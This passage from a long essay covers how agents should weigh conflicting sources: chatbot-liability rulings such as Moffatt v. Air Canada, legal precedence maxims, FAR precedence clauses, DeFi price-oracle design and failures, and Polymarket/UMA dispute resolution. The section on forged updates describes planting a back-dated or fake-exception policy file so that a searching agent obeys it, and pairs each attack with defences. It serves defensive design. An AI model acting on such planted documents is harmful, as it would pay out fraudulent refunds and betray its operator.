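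Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all of the site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Finally, the airline relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

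Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had carelessly given inaccurate information, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was for the difference in fares and the rest was interest and fees. (The two tickets add up to $10 more than the total he used, so Moffatt apparently should have received slightly more.)

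The only evidence of the discounted fare was Moffatt's account of a phone call in which an employee put it at about $380 each way. Rivers accepted that figure because Air Canada was in the best position to know its own fares and had offered no other number. An agent could reason the same way when one party to a dispute could easily produce the deciding record but doesn't.

### Which text to rely on

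The decision settles who bears the cost when a company's texts contradict each other and a customer reasonably relies on the wrong one, but not how to find out which one is wrong. Rivers didn't have to work that out, because Air Canada itself had rejected the chatbot's answer. He also didn't make that answer the airline's policy, so a later passenger who had read the page before flying would have a much weaker claim.

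An AI agent booking for Moffatt might well have opened the link. Doing so could have weakened the legal case, because Moffatt won partly by having no reason to know that one part of the website was inaccurate. But it could also have made the case unnecessary. The two texts conflict only about requests made after travel, so the agent could have asked for the discount before the flight, which neither text rules out. If there was no time for that, it should have warned Moffatt to expect to pay the full fare, since Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at that price. The agent should also have kept a copy of the chatbot's answer, as Moffatt did, because a customer who plans around the less favourable text can still make a claim later under the more favourable one.

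An agent handling refunds for Air Canada could find the policy on the airline's web page, but refusing a refund on that basis can still cost the airline money if the customer relied on what the chatbot said. Unless the airline has decided in advance to pay such claims, the agent should pass them to a person.

### Later rulings on what chatbots tell people

German courts have since reached similar results. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a decision of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm about a cosmetic-treatment company. The company's chatbot had falsely told users that the two doctors who run it were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a claim the company's web pages had never made. The company argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes and would also check the doctors' profiles. The judges disagreed, adding that the company would hardly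 have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted them. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a word filter, which the judges took as proof that it controlled what the chatbot told people. They allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Also in May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results (LG München I, 2026). Two summaries had connected a publisher with companies suspected of dubious practices, although none of the pages they cited made that connection. Google argued that users could check the links. The court held that liability for a statement doesn't normally disappear because users could disprove it by further research, and that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link. When an agent resolves a conflict by merging two documents,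 the merged answer may likewise be a third text for which the agent's operator is responsible.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes a general-purpose chatbot that gave a user a false address for a university campus and "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer, and the court dismissed the claim. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI cannot make legally binding declarations of its own and that the developer hadn't authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. Liang says Chinese courts look for fault in the provider's conduct, so an error alone isn't enough to make the provider liable.

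The Chinese and Canadian decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own terms, which the airline could easily have checked, whereas the Chinese developer had no special knowledge of university campuses. And Rivers held that the airline had been careless with information, not that the chatbot had made a binding promise.

DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. However, a 2025 California law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

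### Three maxims for conflicting laws

These rulings decide who is liable but don't rank the texts. For that, lawyers have three old maxims, usually known by their Latin names:

- *Lex superior*: the higher law prevails over the lower. A constitution overrides a statute, even a newer one.
- *Lex specialis*: the more specific law prevails over the more general one.
- *Lex posterior*: the later law prevails over the earlier one.

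The first maxim follows from the way authority is delegated, since a body that gets its powers from a constitution can't use them to override it. The second keeps both rules in use. If a general rule bans vehicles from a park and a specific one admits ambulances, the specific rule would have no effect unless it took priority, and the ban still covers every other vehicle when it does. Trans-Lex's *Lex specialis-Principle* (2020), an entry in a collection of principles of international business law, applies this maxim to contract terms as well as laws. The third maxim lets lawmakers change the law without having to find and repeal every conflicting older rule.

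The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen at first treated the priority of the later law as a matter of logic. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* gives two objections. A legal system could avoid contradictions just as well by giving priority to the earlier law, and in practice a higher or more specific law often overrides a later one. Carpentier explains in *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts* that Kelsen later came to think that two conflicting rules can both be valid, and that whether anything resolves the conflict depends on which further rules the legal system has adopted. Likewise, two conflicting instructions to an AI agent can both be valid, and whether anything resolves the conflict depends on which further rules the agent has been given.

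The maxims would have given a poor answer in Moffatt's case. Both texts came from the same company and dealt with the same question, so neither had higher authority or was clearly more specific. That leaves the maxim that prefers the later text, which would favor the chatbot's answer. That answer was almost certainly newer than the page, because a chatbot writes or displays its answer when somebody asks. An agent that always followed this maxim would let a company's chatbot override the company's entire website. It is a mistake to apply the maxims to the chatbot, because they rank texts that make rules, and the chatbot was only reporting a rule that the airline had made elsewhere.

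### When a new general rule meets an old exception

Two maxims can conflict. Suppose an airline adopted a rule in 2021 that "Passengers who travelled because of a death in the family may claim a partial refund within 90 days," and another in 2025 saying "No refunds after travel." A bereaved passenger then applies a week after flying. *Lex posterior* favours refusing the refund because the 2025 rule is later, but *lex specialis* favours paying it because the 2021 rule is more specific.

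The usual answer is that the older, specific rule survives. Whoever wrote the general rule was probably thinking of ordinary passengers, and someone who wanted to abolish the bereavement refund could have written that. There are several exceptions:

- The new rule may expressly replace the old one, for example with the words "This policy replaces all earlier refund rules."
- The new text may be a complete code for the subject, with its own list of exceptions. If it lists illness and military service but not bereavement, the airline probably dropped the bereavement refund on purpose.
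- The new rule may come from a higher authority. *Lex superior* normally takes priority over both other maxims, so if a new statute banned such refunds, the airline's older exception would not survive it.

Sometimes neither rule is more specific. If the 2025 rule had been "No refunds on discount tickets", it would cover only discount tickets, while the other rule covers only bereaved passengers. Both would apply to a bereaved passenger with a discount ticket, and *lex specialis* would not determine which one prevails. The agent could choose by date, but the date is weak evidence of what the airline intended, so the agent should ask which rule applies if it has time.

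This flexibility is useful to a judge but risky in an agent. *Después, mas alto y excepcional*, a Spanish-language paper on how the maxims relate to one another, notes that people often use them case by case to justify a particular solution. A model that leans towards refusing refunds could cite a text's date in one case and its specificity in the next, and each explanation would sound reasonable. The designer should therefore fix the order of the maxims in advance and test the agent on pairs of cases that differ only in which answer the customer wants.

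### A written order of precedence

Contracts often avoid the argument by ranking their own parts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs purchases by US federal agencies, has a standard clause for this. FAR's *52.215-8 Order of Precedence-Uniform Contract Format* (1997) resolves any inconsistency in this order:

1. the Schedule, which contains terms such as prices and delivery dates, but without the specifications
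2. representations and other instructions
3. contract clauses
4. other documents, exhibits and attachments
5. the specifications

The wording dates from October 1997 and was unchanged in the version of the regulation that took effect on 13 March 2026.

The FAR clause ranks documents by type, regardless of their date or level of detail. Suppose the Schedule requires delivery of 500 pumps by 1 June, but an attachment gives 1 July. The Schedule outranks the attachment, so the contractor must deliver by 1 June, even if the attachment is newer. Or suppose a contract clause requires a two-year warranty on all parts, but the specifications give one year for rubber seals. Under *lex specialis*, the seals would get one year. Under the FAR clause, they get two, because specifications rank last.

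This makes the result easy to predict, but the clause can't settle a conflict between two attachments, because both have the same rank. Read literally, it would also enforce a typing error, so if the Schedule listed 50 pumps and every other document listed 500, the figure of 50 would prevail.

A shop could write a similar list for its refund agent, with consumer law first, then the published refund policy, then help articles. Chatbot transcripts would not be on the list, since they are only evidence of what a customer was told. The agent can use the list to determine the policy, but the list doesn't bind customers. Sullivan (2024), in *Order of Precedence Uniform Contract Format*, explains that courts enforce order-of-precedence clauses because they treat them as terms both parties agreed to. Air Canada never proved that Moffatt had agreed to rank the web page above the chatbot.

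### Forged updates and invented exceptions

Courts seldom have to ask whether a statute is genuine, because governments publish their laws officially. An agent that searches a company's shared files has no similar assurance that a document is genuine. Each maxim also gives an attacker a different reason to forge one.

*Lex posterior* is the easiest to exploit because anyone can type a date. If a customer manages to place a file headed "Refund policy, revised December 2026" in a folder the agent searches, an agent that prefers the newest policy will follow it. OpenAI's 2025 rule for instructions of equal rank has the same weakness. Genuine dates can mislead too, as they do in company databases. The safest approach is to check authority before date. The shop could keep a register of current policies that only a few employees can change, and have its software ignore any policy not listed there.

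Under *lex specialis*, a specific rule overrides a general one, so an attacker can get around a policy by forging an exception to it. The attacker can leave the real policy alone and add a note that customers whose parcels arrived on a certain day may have a refund without returning the goods. The more closely the note fits the attacker's own order, the more specific it is and the more clearly it overrides the general rule. Even a real exception can do damage if its author had no authority to make it. An agent should accept an exception only from someone who could have changed the general rule. Where a ban should have no exceptions, such as one on revealing card numbers, it helps to write that into the ban.

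*Lex superior*, the rule that the higher-ranking text prevails, suits agents best if they don't rely on a document to state its own rank. An attacker can head a page "From the legal department" as easily as change its date. Software can instead assign the rank based on where the document is stored and who can edit it there. The harder problem is that the highest-ranking text may be missing. A search of the shop's own files will find the refund policy but perhaps not the consumer law that overrides it, and the agent will then apply an invalid policy without detecting any conflict.

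## Price oracles: combining sources that may be wrong or bought

A forged refund policy might get someone a few refunds before the shop notices, but someone who controls the price that a blockchain lending program relies on can take millions of dollars in a single irreversible transaction. The designers of these programs have therefore had to think hard about sources that may be mistaken or dishonest.

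### Why a smart contract cannot look up a price

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. When someone sends an instruction to a smart contract, each computer runs the contract's code, and all must get the same result. If the code fetched a coin's price from a website, two computers could get different prices a second apart and end up with different ledgers. A contract can therefore read only what is already on the blockchain. Somebody has to put the price there, and the computers can verify who sent it but not whether it is true. Programmers call this the oracle problem.

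Lending contracts depend heavily on prices. A contract can't check who a borrower is or sue for the debt, so the borrower has to deposit collateral worth more than the loan. *Systemic Fragility in Decentralized Markets* (Lehar and Parlour, 2022) reports that the collateral is usually worth 1.2 to 1.5 times the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount. Trading programs compete to carry out these liquidations.

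In an example from *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a borrower deposits 3 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, when the price is $3,500. The collateral is worth $10,500, and the borrower takes out a loan of $8,400, the contract's limit of 80 percent. Ether then falls to $3,300, so the collateral supports a loan of only $7,920. A liquidator repays half the loan, $4,200, and receives $4,620 of the borrower's ether, making a $420 profit at the borrower's expense.

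An oracle that reports a market price is only an evidential authority, but the contract acts on whatever price it has stored. If the contract liquidates a loan at a false price, the borrower still loses the collateral.

### How many of seven feeds an attacker needs

A common safeguard is to take the median of several reports. Suppose seven feeds give the price of ether as $1,996, $1,998, $1,999, $2,000, $2,001, $2,003 and $2,006. The median is the fourth, $2,000. The average is almost the same, but anyone who controls one feed can move the average to any value. Changing the $2,006 to $9,000 would raise the average to about $3,000.

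Suppose an attacker wants a false price of $1,000, low enough to liquidate most borrowers. If the attacker controls three of the seven feeds, they can fill only the three lowest places, so the median is the lowest of the four honest reports, which is $1,996 at worst. If they control four, they also fill the fourth place, and the median is $1,000.

Under a precedence rule, the attacker needs to control only the top source, and the other six offer no protection. If the contract accepts a price only when all seven feeds agree to within, say, 1 percent, the attacker needs all seven to force a false price but only one to block every update. An intermediate rule requires at least k of the seven to agree, where k is four or more. It then takes k dishonest feeds to force a false price and 8 − k to block a true one, so raising k makes false prices harder to force but true ones easier to block.

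A median of all seven can also stall, because the contract has to wait for the slowest feed. Chainlink, a widely used oracle network, avoids this with off-chain reporting. Its nodes, the computers that supply the prices, exchange signed reports and send one combined report to the blockchain. With seven nodes, five reports are enough, so they don't have to wait for every node.

Chainlink's method requires fewer than a third of the nodes to be faulty, rather than fewer than half. If a network of n nodes has to tolerate f faulty ones, it can't wait for more than n − f reports, since the faulty nodes may never answer. But the f nodes that haven't answered may all be honest but slow, leaving all f faulty nodes among those that have. Honest reports must still outnumber faulty ones, so n − f must be greater than 2f, and f must therefore be less than n/3. In a network of seven nodes, at most two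 can be faulty.

| Rule for seven feeds | Feeds needed to set a false price | Feeds needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the top feed | 1 (the top one) | 1 (the top one) |
| Median of all seven | 4 | 1 |
| Median of the first five to arrive | 3 | 3 |
| At least five must agree | 5 | 3 |
| All seven must agree | 7 | 1 |

These counts assume independent feeds, since a data company that supplied four of them could set the median by itself.

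The median's protection is also weak when honest feeds are far apart. Suppose a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, trades at 65 cents on one exchange and at almost a dollar on the other six. An attacker who corrupts three of those six can pull the median down to 65 cents, which is still within the range of honest prices.

A median also responds slowly to real changes. OpenZeppelin, which audits smart contracts, pointed this out about an early price feed for the lending protocol Compound. After a sudden crash, the median doesn't show the new price until half the sources have reported it, which takes longer when the blockchain is congested.

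### Averages over time, bands, delays and halts

Some exchanges run entirely on a blockchain, so a contract can read their prices directly. On Uniswap, for example, people trade with a pool of coins, and a formula raises a coin's price as they buy it. An attacker can manipulate that price with a flash loan, which requires no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. The attacker borrows a large sum, buys enough of a coin to double its price, exploits a contract that reads that price, then sells the coin and repays the loan.

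A time-weighted average prevents this by weighting each price by how long it lasted, so a price that existed only within one transaction has no effect. Suppose the average covers 30 minutes and ether is at $2,000. Doubling the price for one minute raises the average only to (29 × 2,000 + 1 × 4,000)/30, or about $2,067. To raise it to $3,000, the attacker would have to hold the price at $4,000 for 15 minutes while other traders sold ether at the inflated price. But the average is just as slow to follow a real crash. If ether drops to $1,200 and stays there, the average ten minutes later is still $1,733.

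In 2020, Compound combined two price sources. Coinbase, a large exchange, signed its prices, and the contract accepted one only if it fell within a band around Uniswap's time-weighted average, called the anchor. An attacker must control both sources to set an arbitrary price. An attacker who controls only Coinbase's price can still choose any value inside the band, and one who controls only the anchor can block true prices.

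In its audit of this design, OpenZeppelin (2020) found a flaw in the backup. If someone stole Coinbase's signing key, Coinbase could declare itself compromised, and the contract would use the Uniswap average from then on. But it would still update the price only when it received a message signed with the old key, so the backup wouldn't work if nobody had such a message.

The width of a band is hard to choose. Lehar and Parlour report that ether fell from over $3,400 to $2,014 on 19 May 2021. If it had fallen all at once, a contract with a 20 percent band around a 30-minute average would have rejected the true price for about 19 minutes, until the average came down far enough.

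Maker, the protocol that created the stablecoin DAI, normally holds each new price for an hour in a contract called the Oracle Security Module before the price takes effect. Anyone can see the pending price, so borrowers have time to add collateral, and Maker can freeze the feed if the price is false. The delay doesn't test the price, so it helps only if someone is watching and can intervene.

A contract can also abstain by halting when its sources diverge, but the designer has to decide exactly what stops. In a later version of Compound's price feed, described in its documentation, Chainlink supplies the price, and the contract doesn't store one that falls outside the band around Uniswap's average. A group of key holders can also switch a market to the Uniswap average by hand. When the contract rejects a price, lending continues at the old one. If the stored price of ether is $2,000 and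 the true price is $1,200, someone could buy one ether for $1,200, borrow $1,500 against it and never repay. A halt should therefore block new loans too.

Some people also have a reason to cause a halt. For example, a borrower facing liquidation could postpone it by disrupting a single feed.

### Compound's liquidations of November 2020

On 26 November 2020, bitcoin and ether both fell by more than 10 percent, and many traders moved money into stablecoins. DAI, which is meant to be worth $1, rose to $1.30 on Coinbase Pro, the exchange that supplied Compound's prices. In *Systemic Fragility in Decentralized Markets*, a set of slides about Lehar and Parlour's paper, the economist Zhiguo He points out that this is an unusual way for loans to fail, because the debts had grown while the collateral hadn't lost value.

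The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020) put the liquidated collateral at $88.4 million. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said 124 users were affected. Compound's *Distribute DAI to Users Affected in the DAI Liquidations* (2021), a proposal to compensate them, reports that liquidators repaid 85,222,475 DAI of debt. Borrowers had paid an 8 percent penalty on that amount, so the proposal offered them 6,817,798 DAI from Compound's reserves. Holders of Compound's token approved it.

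Qin and colleagues reconstructed the largest liquidation. The borrower had deposited 108.5 million DAI and 17.9 million USDC, another dollar stablecoin, and had borrowed 93.2 million DAI and 0.5 million USDC. Compound paid people in its own token for lending and borrowing, which made it worthwhile to do both at once. The contract counted only 75 percent of the collateral but all of the debt, so a rise in DAI increased the debt faster than the borrowing limit:

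| Price of DAI | Borrowing limit | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| $1.08 | $101.30 million | $101.18 million |
| $1.0953 | $102.55 million | $102.61 million |

The liquidator repaid about 46.1 million DAI and received 49.8 million, a profit worth $4.04 million.

The anchor couldn't have prevented this liquidation, because the price that triggered it was less than $1.10, well below $1.30. Mason's *Mass Liquidations On Compound Have Turned Attention To Chainlink As Critical Tool* reports that, according to Leshner, the band was 20 percent wide, so the contract would have accepted $1.0953 even if Uniswap's average had been exactly $1. Hayden Adams, Uniswap's founder, argued that the anchor had kept out the most extreme prices. That may be true, but 20 percent is far too wide for a stablecoin when borrowers leave themselves so little room. With DAI at $1, this borrower's limit was only about 1 percent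 above the debt.

The liquidation also protected nobody, because the borrower had deposited more of each coin than they owed, so no price of DAI could have made the debt worth more than the collateral. The contract's formula makes sense for a loan of one coin against another, but here it counted a rise in DAI's price as added risk when the borrower gained from it.

Compound let anyone submit Coinbase's signed prices to the contract. In this case the liquidator did so in the same transaction as the liquidation. Because the liquidator could choose when to submit a genuine price, they didn't need to forge one.

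As far as anyone has shown, Coinbase's price was an accurate record of what people paid for DAI on Coinbase. According to Mason, DAI also jumped on Uniswap but stayed fairly stable on Kraken and Bitfinex, at prices that would not have triggered the liquidations. Qin and colleagues found that DAI and USDC never differed by more than 11.1 percent in a year of Chainlink's prices that included that day. Coinbase's price was therefore a poor estimate of what DAI was worth in general, which is what a lender needs to know.

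Adding a few exchanges might not have protected the largest borrower. If Coinbase and Uniswap were at $1.30 and Kraken and Bitfinex at $1.02, the median of the four would be $1.16, still high enough to trigger liquidation.

It is unclear whether anyone caused the jump on purpose. Rekt's *Coinbase & The Oracle*, an anonymous article from that day, estimates that someone could have pushed DAI to $1.30 with 100,000 DAI because Coinbase had so few orders. This is a rough figure from a weak source, but it suggests that counting sources is not the best way to measure security, because an attacker will compare the cost of moving a price with the profit. The largest liquidation alone earned about 37 times the estimated 100,000 DAI.

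A small market can also set the price for much larger loans without any fault in the feed. The Defiant's *Pendle Oracle Move Liquidates $36 Million* reports that someone's trades in a pool worth about $9 million lowered a token's price by 2.8 percent. Within about 14 minutes, the drop led to $36.1 million of liquidations on Morpho, a lending protocol that used the pool's price. Two of the companies involved said the feed had worked as designed.

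### USDe on Binance in October 2025

Binance, the company that runs the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, has a problem similar to that of smart contracts. It must value the coins that customers leave as collateral when they trade with borrowed money. In October 2025 it relied heavily on prices from its own exchange to do this. One of the coins was USDe, which a project called Ethena designed to stay close to $1.

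On 10 October, President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on China, and cryptocurrencies crashed. Traders lost a record $19 billion of leveraged positions across the market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). On Binance, USDe fell to 65 cents. *Dune Digest 032* (Armani, 2025) reports that it stayed low there for about 90 minutes while holding its value on Curve, a blockchain exchange where USDe was easier to trade in large amounts.

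A gap like this normally closes quickly, because traders buy the coin where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. In The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly says traders couldn't do that this time because Binance's trading interfaces were failing and nobody could move coins in or out.

People on Binance did sell USDe at 65 cents, so that price was a fair estimate of what Binance could get by selling a customer's coins there at once. But it was a poor guide to whether the customer could repay. Someone who had borrowed $80 against 100 USDe appeared to be $15 short, but held coins that were worth nearly $100 elsewhere. Binance didn't have to sell at that moment, so the customer's ability to repay mattered more. As Qureshi put it, "good liquidation mechanisms don’t trigger on flash crashes."

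Because Binance used its own prices, it could also affect the evidence it relied on. If it sold one customer's USDe on its own exchange, the sale lowered the value it gave to every other customer's USDe. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* calls this a self-referential oracle. Lehar and Parlour found a similar loop in blockchain lending. On 19 May 2021, liquidators took collateral worth $504 million from 2,007 loans. For one coin, their sales caused most of the early fall in its price, and falling prices make more loans eligible for liquidation.

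The false valuations probably didn't start the October crash. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* puts the market's lowest point at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC, but USDe and two other coins, WBETH and BNSOL, fell severely only after 21:36. About 75 percent of the day's liquidations had happened by then, according to an article by MEXC, another exchange, about Binance's later review. This is Binance's own account, and Binance had an interest in the answer, but other traders could easily check the order of events. The false valuations could still have seriously harmed customers whose loans would otherwise have survived.

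Binance paid about $283 million to cover the losses of customers who had used the three coins as collateral. It offered roughly $600 million in compensation overall. In its review, Binance found that its valuations had given too much weight to its own market.

On 6 October, four days before the crash, Binance (2025) announced that it would value WBETH and BNSOL by the official rate at which holders can redeem them for other coins, instead of by their market price. After the crash, it brought the change forward to 11 October. For USDe, it added redemption prices to the valuation and set a minimum price, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025).

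A panic on one exchange can't change a redemption rate. But the rate only reflects what the issuer has promised to pay, so it will stay high even if the issuer runs out of money. Compound's later feed fixes the price of USDC at $1. Nobody can manipulate that number, but if USDC collapsed, the contract would keep lending against it as if it were still worth $1.

### Correct prices and faulty formulas in 2026

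In both of the larger 2026 failures covered here, the outside prices were apparently correct, but the lending protocol used them incorrectly.

On 15 February, Moonwell began valuing a token called cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) explains that the feed gave the token's price in ether, and a new configuration did not multiply it by the price of ether in dollars. Liquidators repaid tiny debts and took about 1,096 cbETH, which left Moonwell with $1.78 million in loans that nobody would repay. An AI tool had written at least part of the code, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Nearly any price band would have rejected this price, which was almost 2,000 times too low.

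On 10 March, a safeguard caused the lending protocol Aave to undervalue wstETH, a token that represents ether earning a return. Aave limits how fast the value of some tokens, including wstETH, can rise, so that nobody can inflate one and borrow too much against it. Because of the return, the value of wstETH in ether should grow slowly and steadily. Aave calculates the limit from an earlier value and the date of that value. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that the two were inconsistent, which made the limit too low. Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH, worth $26 million, from 34 accounts. Aave promised compensation in its post-mortem.

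Adding a safeguard adds code that can fail, and this one could overrule a correct price. Aave might have avoided the liquidations by applying the limit only when it decided how much to lend. The limit exists to stop people from borrowing against inflated collateral, which doesn't require applying it to existing loans.

### Speed and safety

Medians, averages, bands and delays all make a contract slower to adopt a new price, whether the price is true or false. This delay protects borrowers against brief errors but exposes lenders to losses in real crashes. After the DAI liquidations, Leshner said some people thought Compound had worked flawlessly, while others saw "a system hostile to borrowers".

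The safe length of delay depends on the amount of collateral. A $100 loan with $150 of collateral stays covered unless the collateral loses more than a third of its value before the contract reacts. With $120 of collateral, the limit is a sixth. Qin and colleagues cite a 43 percent fall in ether on 13 March 2020. If ether fell that far during a one-hour delay, $150 of collateral would be worth $85.50, and the lender would be $14.50 short. A protocol that uses slower prices should therefore require more collateral. Borrowers then get smaller loans for the same collateral, in return for better protection against errors.

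A contract can take some actions faster than others. If a single feed shows a crash, the contract can refuse new loans for a few minutes, which does little harm even if the feed is wrong. A liquidation is permanent, so it should require more evidence, such as a median of several feeds over several minutes. The A320's designers seem to have made a similar choice by letting a single sensor trigger the stall warning but not the stall protection.

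### What an agent can use

Delays, bands and halts would all work for the shop's refund agent. Its software could hold every refund above $500 for an hour and send the supervisors a list of them. As with Maker's delay, this helps only if the supervisors check the list. A band could reject any refund larger than the original order, which would catch a billing API that started returning amounts in cents instead of dollars.

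A halt is most useful when a jump in disagreements suggests that a source has broken. If the billing API and the bank normally disagree on one order in 200, a single disagreement should go to a supervisor. If they suddenly disagree on one in ten, the software should stop paying refunds automatically until someone finds the cause. An attacker could trigger that halt, so supervisors need a way to approve urgent refunds by hand.

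A similar feedback loop can arise among agents. Suppose an agent reads an unverified message and writes "customer is owed $60" in the order notes. The next day, another agent finds the note and treats it as a record. Software should mark what agents have written so that no agent later counts it as an independent source. A customer can also mislead an agent with a genuine bank statement, for example by sending one from before the shop refunded the money. An agent should get such records directly from the bank where possible, or at least check that they cover the whole period.

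The median is harder to apply to questions other than price. It works for prices because they have an order, and because honest reports of $1,996 and $2,003 support each other even though they differ. When the answers are labels, as with the security detectors, two honest sources that choose different labels split the vote. There is no middle value between two engineers' names, or between "refund due" and "no refund due". Prediction markets have the same problem when they settle whether an event happened.

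Prices also usually change in small steps, so a large jump is a warning sign. Other data can change completely in one legitimate update, as when a support ticket closes or a customer moves house. A limit on how far a value can move from the previous one would either reject these updates or have no meaning.

The biggest difference is the number of sources. Ether has many price feeds because people trade it on many exchanges. Only the shop's billing system and the customer's bank recorded what the shop charged last Tuesday, so an attacker needs to corrupt at most two sources, whichever rule the agent follows.

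## Prediction markets: settling a bet when the named sources disagree

A prediction market sells contracts on questions such as who will win an election. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, while a "No" contract does the opposite. If "Yes" costs 75 cents, traders put the chance of a payout at about 75 percent. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, so it needs an oracle to supply the outcome of each event.

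### Two winners in Venezuela

Venezuela held a presidential election on 28 July 2024, and one Polymarket contract would pay out if President Nicolás Maduro won. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a blog post written during the dispute that followed, reproduces the contract's rules. Official information from Venezuela was the "primary resolution source", but "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice".

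The electoral authority, the CNE, declared that Maduro had won with about 51 percent of the vote, against 44 percent for Edmundo González. GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?* reports that the CNE was aligned with Maduro, that independent exit polls contradicted the declared result, and that several world leaders doubted it. According to the news site CriptoNoticias, the CNE never published the tally sheets behind its figures. The opposition said it held more than 83 percent of those sheets and that they showed González had won. Rekt's *Hedging Bets* reports that the opposition put over 24,000 voting receipts online.

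The rule has two natural readings. If "primary" sets an order of precedence, the CNE's declaration decides the contract, and press reports count only when there is no official result. If "also suffice" means that either source is enough alone, the rule supports both answers. Whoever wrote it seems to have assumed that the sources would agree. The post's author thought the wording ambiguous but would have settled the contract for Maduro because of the word "primary".

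After the CNE's announcement, the price of the Maduro contract rose to 95 cents, but it had fallen to 57 cents by 5 August, shortly before the dispute ended. The people who decide Polymarket's disputes settled the market in favor of González. About $6.15 million had been bet on it.

Two other prediction sites had asked almost the same question. Manifold's rule was to settle on whoever the CNE declared the winner, which left no room for dispute. Metaculus relied on the CNE's official results "or other credible sources", which is about as vague as Polymarket's rule, and settled in favor of Maduro. An agent that looked up the winner in settled markets would therefore get different answers on different sites. A settlement determines who gets paid, but it is only weak evidence of how Venezuelans voted.

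Polymarket wrote a much better rule for the US presidential election that November. According to UMA's *U.S. Presidential Election* (2024), the market would settle once the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate. If they never did, it would settle on whoever was inaugurated on 20 January. The rule would have worked in the 2000 election, when Fox and NBC called the race for George W. Bush on the night and then withdrew the call, while the Associated Press held back. Traders would have waited longer for their money, but nobody would have had to argue about what "primary" meant.

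### How a contract reaches a vote

Polymarket sends most of its questions to UMA, a system of smart contracts that a company called Risk Labs develops. UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts an answer unless someone objects. Polymarket describes the process as follows:

1. A proposer submits an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market settles, and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
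3. A dispute opens a second round with a new proposal. The market ignores the first round, so one careless proposal doesn't delay it for days.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, holders of UMA's token vote. They have 24 to 48 hours to debate the evidence on Discord, a chat service, and about 48 hours to vote. A disputed market takes four to six days in all.

Token holders submit encrypted answers and reveal them only after the vote closes, so nobody can copy the others. A holder's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they have staked, meaning locked up for voting. Rock'n'Block's *Inside UMA Oracle* explains that holders who vote with the minority, or don't vote, lose part of their stake. Voters can also answer that it is too early to say, in which case the market stays open and a new round begins later.

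Since August 2025, UMA has let only approved accounts propose answers, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025), but anyone can still dispute them. The first list had 37 accounts, belonging to employees of Risk Labs and Polymarket and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95 percent accuracy. Inexperienced proposers had often submitted answers too early, which cost them their bonds and could delay a market by up to four days.

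Polymarket's documentation contradicts UMA's on who can propose a resolution. In late November 2026, Polymarket still told readers that "anyone can propose", while UMA described a list of approved proposers. An agent choosing between the two pages should follow UMA's, because UMA's contract enforces the list and Polymarket's page is probably out of date. Better still, the agent could read the contract itself, since the contract determines which proposals are accepted and will reject one from an unapproved proposer.

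The two-hour window can also be shorter or longer. UMA says a simple sports result, for example, could settle after 15 minutes. If Risk Labs' automated review flags a proposal, the window stays open until the company's staff end it, so a mistaken flag only delays settlement.

A $750 bond discourages careless traders from filing disputes, but not determined ones. Forcing a vote takes two disputes, so a trader who files both risks $1,500. If winning the vote would make the trader's contracts pay $20,000, disputing is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 7 percent (1,500/21,500).

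By November 2026, Polymarket was also running markets on a new set of contracts, Protocol V2. The bonds and challenge windows in its documentation stayed the same, but UMA's own team now opens each question and chooses its bond and window. The link between V2 and UMA, which OpenZeppelin audited in July 2026, keeps the system of proposals and disputes, but only approved accounts can make a result final. The code does not limit how long a question can stay unresolved.

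V2 may also let Polymarket settle a market without UMA. OpenZeppelin mentions a way for Polymarket's administrator or an arbitrator to set the result. Polymarket's *Get resolution state* lists "arbitration" as a possible stage and an ordinary blockchain account as a possible source of a result. Short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices don't involve UMA, because Chainlink's time-weighted average settles them automatically.

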